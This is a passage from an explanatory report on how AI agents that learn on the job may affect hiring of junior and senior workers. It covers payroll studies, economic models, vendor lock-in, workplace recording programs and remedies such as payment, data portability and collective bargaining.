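All these figures need some caution because they count advertisements rather than jobs. AI has made advertisements easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which employers who had AI help posted more jobs that they were less serious about filling. That would make hiring look healthier than it is. National survey data are less alarming than the fall in entry-level advertisements. *Class of 2026* (2026), from EPI, a Washington research institute, reports job growth in the occupations that young graduates usually enter, and only a slight rise over three years in the share of recent graduates working in jobs that don't require a degree.

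### How much of the decline is due to AI?

AI has probably not saved enough time to cause large job losses across the economy. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses these surveys to estimate how many jobs would be lost if firms cut one paid hour for every hour saved. In one of its calculations, an occupation in which AI did a tenth of the work would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. The employment data could not rule out a loss of that size, since they could not rule out losses of up to 3.9%.

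Studies that find no overall decline in employment can't rule out that AI has replaced some workers. SIEPR reports, for example, that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. This is good evidence against mass displacement, but a loss of one job in a hundred could easily go unnoticed in such figures.

A loss of that size would be enough to account for the missing young workers. In the payroll sample, people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups made up less than 6% of all workers in 2022. A shortfall of about a fifth among them comes to roughly 1% of all workers, less than the share of hours that workers say AI saves them. Firms could therefore have produced the whole shortfall by using about half of the saved hours to hire fewer beginners. But they may not have done so, because the shortfall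 began before most of this AI use, and workers might have spent the saved time on other tasks.

No study has directly measured how much of the decline AI caused. The last row of the earlier table is a reasonable starting point. After allowing for interest rates, education and working from home together, 8.0 of the original 17.9 percentage points remain, or about 45%. The margin of error runs from a 19-point decline to a 3-point gain, so these data are compatible with AI having caused all of the gap or none of it. The true share could be higher than 45% if AI hurts graduates because of what they studied. It could be lower if exposed occupations had other problems that the study didn't measure, which the Danish results suggest is possible.

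On current evidence, AI might account for a quarter to a half of the shortfall in the payroll data, with a larger share since 2024 than before. This is a judgment, and someone who gave more weight to the Danish study could reasonably choose a figure close to zero. A quarter to a half would be about five to ten of the employer's 21 missing young workers in the first example. Nationally, AI probably accounts for proportionally fewer missing workers, because the gap in the national survey is smaller.

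### Tools without a career behind them

These studies provide little direct evidence about copyable experience, because almost none of the AI systems that firms used during these years kept much of what they learned at work. Anthropic released its preview of dreaming only in May 2026, a month before the payroll data end. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data end more than a year earlier.

In this period, firms could copy mostly the knowledge that developers had put into a model before selling it. If that knowledge alone led employers to hire fewer beginners, agents that also learned each employer's work could have a larger effect. A small effect so far would not be very reassuring, because the systems in use had to start afresh with nearly every task. If the decline came mostly from remote work or interest rates, it would be almost no evidence of how agents that learn on the job would affect hiring.

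The workers affected are mostly the youngest, which is consistent with AI tools that lack work experience. In payroll data going back to 2018, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is 17.9 percentage points for people aged 22 to 25, 4.8 for those aged 26 to 30 and 1.4 for those aged 31 to 34. Only the gap for the youngest group is clearly different from zero. Agents that kept what they learned might extend the gap to older groups, but there was little sign of that by June 2026.

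## Would junior or senior workers lose more?

Beginners seem to have lost more than experienced workers so far. A likely reason is that language models have much of the codified knowledge that beginners bring from school, but little of the tacit knowledge that people build up at work. Agents that learned on the job would acquire tacit knowledge too, which could remove the protection it has given senior workers. If those agents pooled a whole industry's experience, mid-career workers would probably lose the most, as long as younger workers could still find trades that agents had not learned.

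### Codified and tacit jobs in the payroll data

The payroll study that found a 19% shortfall in young workers' employment also sorted jobs by the kind of knowledge they need. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to score 7,514 job titles, with their descriptions, from 1 to 10 on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. The instructions listed mathematics, law and record-keeping as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, coaching and judging the quality of people or things as examples of tacit knowledge. The researchers then averaged the scores for each occupation and divided occupations into high and low on each scale. An occupation can be high on both, as claims handling probably would be.

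Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Employment of older workers has grown faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Both results fit the idea that AI substitutes for what people learn at school and makes what they learn at work more useful.

The result for young workers is no longer statistically significant when the study adjusts for the share of workers with degrees, though that adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. The result for experienced workers remains significant after the adjustment. But leading and managing staff counts toward a job's score on the tacit scale, so that result might partly reflect growth in management jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

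The study's data on how people use Claude show a similar age pattern. For each standard deviation increase in how often users hand over whole tasks, employment growth is 10 points lower for young workers, 3.6 points lower for people aged 26 to 30, and less than one point lower for those over 40. Where users more often work alongside the model, employment has grown about 2.4 points faster for people aged 41 to 49 and 1.5 points faster for those over 50, with no clear gain for the young. The gains for older workers are small, and they come from a period when AI tools learned almost nothing at work.

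### What German managers say they would do

Managers also seem to think AI is better suited to simple work than to judgment. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* reports an experiment, run mostly between June and August 2026, with managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Each manager imagined a lasting need for more capacity in work that entry-level employees usually do. About half, chosen at random, read that this was standardized work, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries. The rest read that the work, such as preparing individual recommendations, required professional judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving.

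The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was about 3.2 for standardized work and 0.54 points lower for complex work. They also rated how important it was for a person to review the AI's output. That average was 4.3 for standardized work and only 0.15 points higher for complex work.

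The study describes four ways in which AI could reduce demand for juniors:

- AI makes each junior more productive, so a firm needs fewer of them.
- AI takes over the simple tasks that juniors usually do.
- Firms keep junior posts but fill them with harder work, and so look for recruits who already have some senior skills.
- Seniors supervise AI instead of supervising juniors.

The experiment mostly supports the explanation that AI takes over simple tasks. Both groups of managers were considering entry-level employees, so the difference in their answers must come from the type of work. If higher productivity were the whole explanation, the type of work should have made little difference. The experiment did not test whether firms would look for more senior skills in new recruits.

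The idea that seniors will benefit by supervising AI has less support. Before reading about the imagined work, managers said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. About 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level employees and 6% more. For experienced employees, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% more. Most expected no change for either group. On balance, the managers expected juniors to lose more, but they didn't expect seniors to gain.

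These answers are about the future and an imagined situation, and firms may act differently. Managers at firms with falling revenue were also more likely to expect AI to reduce entry-level hiring (42%, compared with 29% at firms with mixed or steady revenue). Some of them may have been blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

The managers presumably preferred people for complex work because they doubted that AI had enough judgment or knowledge of the context. An agent that had worked on an insurer's claims for several years might have both, and managers could then be as willing to use it for complex claims as for simple ones.

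### When workers pass hard problems to experts

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model what happens when AI has tacit knowledge. People in the model differ only in z, the share of problems they can solve. Workers try to solve each problem and pass the ones they can't solve to an expert. Each question takes the expert a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, whether or not the expert knows the answer. One expert can therefore support

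n = 1 ÷ [h × (1 − z)]

workers. If juniors can settle 60% of claims alone and each question takes half as long as a claim, one senior can support 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 5 juniors.

Firms can then rent AI agents that all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can work on problems itself or advise people, while a non-autonomous agent can only advise. There is enough computing power that some agents have no person to work with.

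The table shows what people would earn under the model's formulas, using the values from the paper's illustrations. People's knowledge is spread evenly from none to complete, and h is one half. Pay of 1 equals the value of solving one problem in the time it takes to attempt one.

| Agents available | Pay of someone who can solve nothing alone | Someone who can solve 85% | Someone who can solve everything |
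|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous, can solve 42.5% | 0.27 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous, can solve 85% | 0.43 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| Advice only, can solve 42.5% | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.56 |
| Advice only, can solve 85% | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.24 |

Weak autonomous agents hurt beginners and help experts. The agents do routine work cheaply, and the best experts switch from helping beginners to handling problems agents can't solve. Beginners then face more competition, and the people they can ask for help know less.

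Pay rises by almost half for a worker who can solve 85% of problems while agents know much less than she does. Once they know as much as she does, her pay falls to 0.85, below what it was without AI, because an agent can do the same work. Beginners then earn more than they did without AI, because good advice has become cheap. Someone who can solve every problem still gains from supervising agents, but she would also lose if agents could solve every problem.

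Beginners do best when agents can only give advice, which fits the large gains for weaker workers in the customer-support study. But output is then lower than with autonomous agents, because some computing power goes unused.

An insurer's staff might do worse than the model predicts, because an insurer has a limited number of claims. Ide and Talamàs assume there are always more problems than people and agents can attempt, so nobody becomes unemployed. In a version of the model where agents could attempt every available problem, everyone who knew less than the agents would lose their job. People in the model also never learn, so we can't tell from a beginner's higher pay whether she would ever become an expert.

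### How the advantage could move between juniors and seniors

*The Capability Transfer* models how demand for each group might change over time. It divides a firm's work into codified tasks, which juniors do, and tacit tasks, which seniors do. If c is the codified share, and each junior produces p_L and each senior p_H, then

juniors needed = c ÷ p_L

seniors needed = (1 − c) ÷ p_H.

AI first makes juniors much faster at codified tasks. If their productivity on these tasks rises by 49%, as in the paper's main scenario, the firm needs about a third fewer juniors. AI models then gradually learn tasks that used to require a senior's judgment, and juniors using AI take these over. If the share of work that juniors can do rose from 50% to 60%, the firm would need 20% more juniors and 20% fewer seniors than if the share had stayed at 50%.

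Some tacit work is similar at many firms, so AI developers can learn it from any of them. The paper assumes they codify 10% of the uncodified part each year, while 3% of the codified part becomes outdated. The codified share of this work would eventually settle at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.03), or 77%. Other tacit work is specific to one firm, and AI can learn it only if that firm records what its seniors do, for instance by keeping their corrections to the AI's drafts.

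| | Firm saves nothing from its seniors | Firm saves their corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest number of juniors | 19% below 2022, in 2027 | 11% below 2022, in 2027 |
| Juniors' share of staff in 2035 (58% in 2022) | 66% | 75% |
| Number of seniors in 2035 | 32% below 2022 | 45% below 2022 |
| Seniors laid off by 2035, per ten in 2022 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Seniors who retire and are not replaced, per ten | 1.9 | 1.7 |

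Juniors end up with a larger share of jobs, but fewer of them ever become seniors. When the firm saves none of its seniors' experience, most of the lost senior jobs disappear because people retire and too few juniors have learned enough to replace them. Juniors' average skill also falls from 0.73 to 0.39 by 2035, on a scale where a senior's skill is 1, because they hand more of their work to AI.

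The paper has evidence for some parts of this account, but it assumes how fast AI learns tacit work, what share of work is codified at the start, and what share is specific to one firm. The model also takes the spread of AI as given, which is largely why junior employment reaches its lowest point in 2027. The productivity gains are better supported, since they are consistent with several experiments.

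Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, received over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models but sped up after ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that people write down less of what they know when they can ask an AI instead of each other, but it doesn't show how quickly AI learns what they don't write down.

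Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics adopted an AI detection system, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Senior workers who rely on AI may therefore lose skill too. But the study was not randomized, so other differences between the two periods could explain some of the fall.

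The model's predictions for seniors also conflict with the payroll data. Firms should have had 7% to 14% fewer seniors by mid-2026, but employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has held steady or grown. The paper suggests that this is because firms have kept seniors they no longer need and demand has grown. It also acknowledges that the data would look the same if AI were not learning tacit work at all. In that case, firms would permanently need fewer juniors, and seniors would keep their advantage.

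### Three ages, three kinds of agent

Suppose a 23-year-old wants to start at the insurer for $40,000 a year, while a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old handler each earn $70,000. The two handlers earn the same because raises shrink over a career. All three plan to retire at 65.

The table shows estimates of the pay each handler would lose over the rest of her career, with future pay discounted at 3%. The estimates use the earlier breakdown of the experience premium, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. They also assume that both handlers stay in work.

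| Age | Agents with codified knowledge only | Agents with one insurer's experience | Agents with pooled experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | $63,000 | Little, if rivals still hire | $255,000 |
| 40 | Little, or a gain | $35,000 | $279,000 |
| 60 | Little, or a gain | $35,000 | $73,000 |

Agents with only codified knowledge can apply the policy wording but can't detect when a caller is lying. The 23-year-old loses the most, because the insurer has less simple work for her. She would lose $63,000 if she spent two years in a $30,000 job before getting her first claims post, and then received every later raise two years late. The two handlers might gain if the agents left them more time for difficult claims. The 60-year-old could choose to work a few years longer.

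If the insurer trained agents only on its own files and laid off the 40-year-old, she could take a job at a rival for $12,500 a year less, as in the earlier layoff example. If she took five years to work back up to her old pay, the move would cost her about $35,000. The 23-year-old could also apply to rivals.

The 60-year-old would lose a similar amount if a rival hired her, but a rival might hesitate to teach its systems to someone who planned to leave in five years. If nobody hired her, she would lose about $321,000 in pay, much more than she would lose by giving up her experience premium. An early pension could replace some of that pay.

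Other insurers could also train agents on their own files. Those agents would learn different office routines but much the same things about leaks, builders and dishonest claims. If most insurers did this, handlers would find few other insurers that needed their skill, even though no insurer had shared its data.

Suppose agents pooled the whole industry's experience and also learned each insurer's routines, eliminating the $16,000 a year that workers earn for their claims skill and knowledge of their insurer. The 40-year-old would lose that amount for 25 years and the 60-year-old for only five. If the 40-year-old also lost her job, she might earn only $46,000 at a rival with the same agents, which would raise her loss to about $418,000.

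The 23-year-old's loss is almost as large as the 40-year-old's, and without the 3% interest rate it would be larger ($520,000 compared with $400,000). But she has not yet earned this money or invested in the skill behind it, and she could choose another trade if she foresaw the loss.

The 40-year-old has already accepted years of low pay while she learned. *The Capability Transfer* estimates that producing one expert costs €433,000, counting tuition, lost earnings and unpaid study, and that the worker bears 93% of this. The estimate seems high for a claims handler, since it includes five hours of study a week for twenty years. Still, all workers need time to earn back what they spent on training. A handler has collected most of the return by 60, but at 40 much of it is still to come. Mid-career workers are also owed more deferred pay than those near retirement. In the earlier example of a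 forty-year bargain, the employer owes a worker $150,000 after twenty years but only about $28,500 after 38.

Retraining is more worthwhile for the 40-year-old than for the 60-year-old. If pooled agents had cut their pay to $54,000, two years of full-time study would cost each of them $108,000 in lost earnings. Even if the course were free and led straight back to a $70,000 job, recovering that cost would take almost seven years of work. After the course, the 40-year-old would have 23 years left before retiring at 65, while the 60-year-old would have only three.

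Savings help the 60-year-old most. If each handler had $200,000 and spent $40,000 a year, the money would last the 60-year-old until she retired, but the 40-year-old would run out at 45. The 40-year-old has also probably saved less and is more likely to have young children. The 23-year-old probably has almost no savings, although she may have fewer people to support.

The 23-year-old's advantage depends on having another trade to enter. If agents pooled experience in most occupations at about the same time, choosing a different career or retraining would help her little. She would then probably lose more than either handler, because she has 42 working years ahead and little money saved.

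The 23-year-old could also lose heavily if the agents arrived later. If they took ten years, the 60-year-old would already have retired on full pay. The 23-year-old would be 33, with a decade of training and 32 working years left in which she had expected to benefit from it.

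## Who becomes hard to replace when agents hold the experience?

Whoever controls an agent's experience has the bargaining power that an experienced worker would otherwise have. That would probably be the AI vendor if only the vendor could run what the agent had learned, and the employer if it could move that learning to another vendor's system. Senior staff who direct agents would also have some power, though their corrections might teach the agents to work without them. The workers who supplied the experience have little legal claim to it. Most of the proposed remedies would help these workers more than they would help people still looking for a first job.

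### Insiders and outsiders

Unemployed people rarely get jobs by offering to do them for less than the current staff. Lindbeck and Snower (2000), in *Insiders versus Outsiders*, explain this by the cost of replacing people. Firms have to recruit and train newcomers, and often have to compensate the people they dismiss. Current employees, the insiders, can therefore hold out for more than outsiders would accept, up to

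highest insider pay = outsider's pay + (cost of replacement ÷ years the replacement stays).

Suppose a claims handler earns $70,000 a year, and an outsider who would be just as good after training would do her job for $62,000. If replacing her costs $40,000 and the outsider would stay for five years, that adds $8,000 a year. The employer would save nothing by replacing her, so she can keep her current salary.

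Perhaps $25,000 of the replacement cost goes to recruiting and training, which Lindbeck and Snower call production-related costs. The remaining $15,000 is rent-related, meaning it comes from insiders' efforts to protect their position. It could include severance pay that insiders lobbied for, or work that goes wrong because the handler's friends won't help the person who undercut her. Insiders can protect their position in such ways without a union or strong employment law, especially where people work in teams.

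In principle, a young outsider could get hired by accepting very low pay until she became an insider. But she may have no savings, the pay may be below the minimum wage, and the firm might dismiss her just before her pay was due to rise. Insiders also have a reason to keep starting pay high, because low starting pay would encourage the firm to hire more recruits, who would later compete for the insiders' jobs.

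An agent that knows the insurer well might be expensive to replace, but it doesn't bargain or collect a wage. Lindbeck and Snower extend their argument to any buyer who would have to pay to change suppliers, so the agent's supplier would hold the bargaining power. If the insurer could copy everything the agent knew into a competitor's product, replacing the agent would cost almost nothing and the supplier would not have that power.

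Stored experience can also weaken human insiders' bargaining position. If it cut the cost of recruiting and training the handler's replacement from $25,000 to $5,000, the most she could demand would fall to $66,000. That would help a young outsider, provided the insurer still wanted a person in the job.

### Could the AI vendor lock customers in?

Customers can now switch between AI models almost freely, Patel writes in his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He can start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. He argues that once models learn from session to session, changing vendors will be like firing an employee who has spent months learning about the firm and training a replacement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has compared AI labs to cloud computing companies, which earn high margins even though their services are similar. Patel thinks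 they can do this because switching between them is slow and expensive, and he expects AI vendors to gain the same advantage.

The size of that advantage depends on how quickly a new vendor's agents could catch up. Suppose the insurer rents 50 agents for $40,000 a year each, or $2 million a year in total, and the new vendor's agents would do half as much work until they learned the job. The table shows the lost work, valued at its rental cost and spread over a two-year contract.

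| Time to catch up | Cost of switching | Extra the current vendor could charge |
|---|---|---|
| One week | $19,000 | 0.5% |
| Three months | $250,000 | 6% |
| One year | $1 million | 25% |

Competitors could offer the insurer a discount to cover the cost of switching, expecting to recover the money once it depended on them. Patel thinks labs may similarly subsidize customers who let models train on their sessions, much as Google gives away search, and may deny their best models to customers who refuse.

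He also expects learning from deployment to help whichever lab is ahead, because a better model attracts more demanding work and learns more from it. A lab that held a model back would then miss some of that learning. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June, and a rival could have spent those four months learning from customers.

The value of a lead in experience depends on how steep the learning curve is. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of experience, as in Wright's airplane factories, a vendor with ten times a rival's experience has costs 52% lower. If they fall by 5% with each doubling, the vendor's costs are 16% lower. The percentage gap lasts as long as the leader keeps ten times the experience, unless the agents eventually stop learning from more of it. Patel himself has doubted that a millionth AI consultant would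 find much left to learn.

Notes could limit a vendor's power because they are easy to move. Anthropic lets customers export them, and other models can read them. An insurer could even have two vendors' agents work from one shared folder of notes. But adapters, which helped more than notes did on unfamiliar puzzles, don't work with other models, so the most useful learning may be the hardest to move.

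Ekelhart and colleagues also point out that AI products often use internal systems to store memories and record changes to them, so a customer may be unable to list what its agents have learned, let alone extract it. They suggest that employers may need contracts that give them the right to export and audit this material.

The insurer can protect itself by keeping its own records of claims, corrections and outcomes. It could then train a competing vendor's agent on twenty years of files instead of waiting for that agent to build up the same experience. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and keep both the model and the adapter. It would have to run the model itself and perhaps accept weaker performance, but no vendor could raise the price or take the model away.

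Vendors therefore seem likely to gain some power over customers, but not enough to charge whatever they like while several of them sell good models. Customers that leave their only usable records with one vendor would be much worse off.

### Would the largest firms pull ahead?

If insurers kept their experience private, a large insurer could learn from more claims than a small one. It could also run private weights more cheaply, because it would have enough simultaneous requests to use the chips efficiently. A small insurer could catch up by renting an agent that had learned from many firms, but it might have to contribute its own files, and it might become more dependent on the vendor.

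Agents can also concentrate a market because one agent can take many jobs at once. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market in which 100 agents bid for work and the platform chose between them by price and reputation. Concentration was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent gets an equal share and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all the jobs were of one type and 0.24 when there were 64 types, because agents could then build reputations in different niches.

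These agents chose their actions at random, so the market's rules caused the concentration, not clever bidding. Real insurers also compete on price, brand and the capital they hold to pay claims. Still, the result suggests that experience is more likely to entrench one firm in routine water-damage claims than across a mix of storm, theft and factory-fire claims. If one insurer did dominate, claims handlers would have fewer other employers to choose from.

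### Are the people who direct agents safe?

Senior employees might be the hardest to replace, since they know where agents fail and can take responsibility for the results. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) gives this some support. It assesses how well 17,951 work tasks suit reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores. AI models rated each task on eight features, such as how easily software could check the result or simulate the setting. Tasks that need a human body scored zero.

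Insurance claims and policy processing clerks scored 70 out of 100, among the ten highest of 894 occupations. Scores averaged 37.0 for entry-level workers, 42.9 for mid-level workers and 34.2 for executives. This fits the idea that mid-career workers have a lot to lose from agents that learn on the job. But the differences are modest, and because everyone in an occupation gets the same score, the index can't show whether a senior claims handler is safer than a junior one.

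Agents can also learn from the people who direct them, and so need less direction. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in April 2026 that he wanted agents to do most of the work while people "direct, review and help them improve". According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), he also wanted agents to notice where people had stepped in and do better next time. Suppose a senior at the insurer corrects 100 mistakes a week, and her corrections reduce that number by a fifth each month. After a year, she would have about seven a week to correct.

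A senior employee would keep her position longer if the law required a person to approve decisions. Lindbeck and Snower note that insiders, who make up most of the electorate in rich countries, often use their political influence to make dismissal more expensive. Senior staff could use theirs to campaign for approval rules. The rules would also help beginners if firms had to train successors, but not if one senior employee could approve the work of a thousand agents.

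### Recording employees at work

Meta's plan depended on recording its own staff. Its Model Capability Initiative logged American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. Meta told Reuters that its models needed real examples of how people use computers, and that it would not use the data to assess employees' performance. At the time, the company was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce.

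Employees could not opt out at first. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Later that month, the company suspended the program because the data had become accessible to all employees. Quartz (2026) reported that the exposed material included private conversations and performance data and, by one employee's account, tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it.

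More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the program. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the program was still suspended and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not said whether it used the recordings to train any models. Keystrokes show what someone did much better than why they did it, so the program is better evidence of what employers want than of how much expertise they can capture this way.

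A Chinese project called colleague.skill aimed more directly at judgment. Zhou Tianyi, a researcher in Shanghai, built it in March 2026. It turns a worker's data from office apps into an agent that can write weekly reports and review code. Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) describes it as an attempt to preserve a team's memory. Zhou has also said it began as satire, according to Digital Today. Digital Today also cites a report that some Chinese companies were pressing staff to document their procedures and decisions for AI tools.

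Workers may not know they are training a machine. In *Training Your Replacement One Keystroke at a Time*, De Stefano describes an academic editor who corrected the work of new "assistant editors" and learned only later that they were an AI system. Her fee then fell, although she said correcting the system could take longer than editing from scratch. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, a union, 36% of AI data workers said they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

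### Who owns what a worker knows?

An employer generally owns the letters and files that staff produce as part of their job, and it can protect its trade secrets. Employees can generally take their ordinary skill and experience to another employer. An agent trained on the handler's letters blurs this division, because the insurer owns the letters but may extract her general skill from them. When she left, both she and the insurer would have that skill, but she would lose the prompts, notes and examples she had built up in its systems.

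Ekelhart and colleagues leave open who should own such material. Employers pay for the work and have to protect clients' secrets, and colleagues contribute to what each worker knows. Employment, trade secret, copyright and data protection law raise separate questions, and none gives the handler a clear right to the lessons in an agent.

Laws on recording staff vary by country. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, thought European law would probably prohibit a program like Meta's. German courts, for example, allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

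European data rights protect workers less once an agent has learned from the recordings. A worker's right to take her data elsewhere covers only personal data she provided, not what a system has inferred from it. Her right to have data erased has exceptions. The record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems and don't require records of who contributed what.

Refusing to take part is risky in the United States, where employers can dismiss most workers without giving a reason. De Stefano sees more hope in Canada's law of constructive dismissal, which treats a worker as dismissed if her employer imposes a major change to her job. But an employer could reply that her title, pay and hours had not changed.

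### Why workers might withhold what they know

Every lesson the handler records makes her easier to replace, so she has a reason to withhold the best ones. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are more reluctant to share what they know with AI than with each other. In the experiment, 61 full-time professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources worked through a simulated problem from their own field, such as a customer demanding a discount, and explained their reasoning. An AI model then extracted reusable lessons from their answers. The researchers asked half the participants to share this material with human professionals and the other half to share it with AI systems.

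In the human group, 30 of 31 people agreed to share, compared with 23 of 30 in the AI group. The AI group also expected to lose more influence and control. Results were similar when participants decided whether to contribute to a real collection of skills. The sample was small and nobody's job was at stake, so real employees might refuse more often, or feel less able to refuse.

Withholding knowledge works poorly when several people have it. If 20 claims handlers can all spot an old leak, the insurer needs to learn how from only one of them, and the other 19 gain nothing by staying silent. Recording software also captures much of what people would not volunteer, and avoiding AI tools could make a handler slower than her colleagues.

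Some workers have tried to resist. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager in China, responded to colleague.skill with an "anti-distillation skill", according to Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*. She objected that people who write the most detailed reports become the easiest to replace. If experienced staff start writing less down in response, beginners will suffer too, because they learn from the same reports.

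### Payment, portability and bargaining

De Stefano argues that workers whose activity trains an agent are doing two jobs for one wage, and that employers should pay for the second. Some people are already paid to train AI, typically $20 to $200 an hour, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). If the insurer paid a 40-year-old handler $100 an hour for 100 hours of teaching, she would receive $10,000, less than 4% of the $279,000 she could lose if agents pooled the industry's experience.

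A vendor that sold her methods to a hundred insurers could afford to pay her far more. But 20 handlers with the same knowledge would compete to sell it, pushing the price down, and nobody could work out how much the agent had learned from each of them. Payment would therefore mainly help people with rare knowledge. A 23-year-old applicant has no experience to sell, though she could lose almost as much future pay as the 40-year-old.

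Portability rules that let the insurer move its agents' memory to another vendor would protect it from its current vendor and help new vendors compete. They would do little for the insurer's staff, and if competition made agents cheaper and more useful, the agents might even replace staff sooner.

Rules that let workers take their own material with them would help the handler change employers. Ekelhart and colleagues propose recording who contributed each item when the system first saves it. They would also have the system split each memory into a general lesson, which the worker could take, and the details of the case, which would stay with the employer. They don't yet know whether software can do this reliably. The lessons wouldn't help her much if the next insurer's agents had already learned them.

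Collective bargaining deals better with the problem of 20 handlers who know the same thing, because they could agree on terms together instead of undercutting one another. De Stefano wants to require employers to bargain while they develop such systems and before they introduce them. Handlers could then negotiate limits on recording, a share of the savings or guarantees against layoffs. Their position would be weaker if the insurer could rent an agent that had learned the trade elsewhere.

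A union of current handlers might also protect its members at the expense of outsiders. If the union won a promise of no layoffs, the insurer could still give each retiree's post to agents and never hire another beginner. The union could instead ask the insurer to spend part of its savings on junior posts, but union members would be giving up money for people who don't yet work there.
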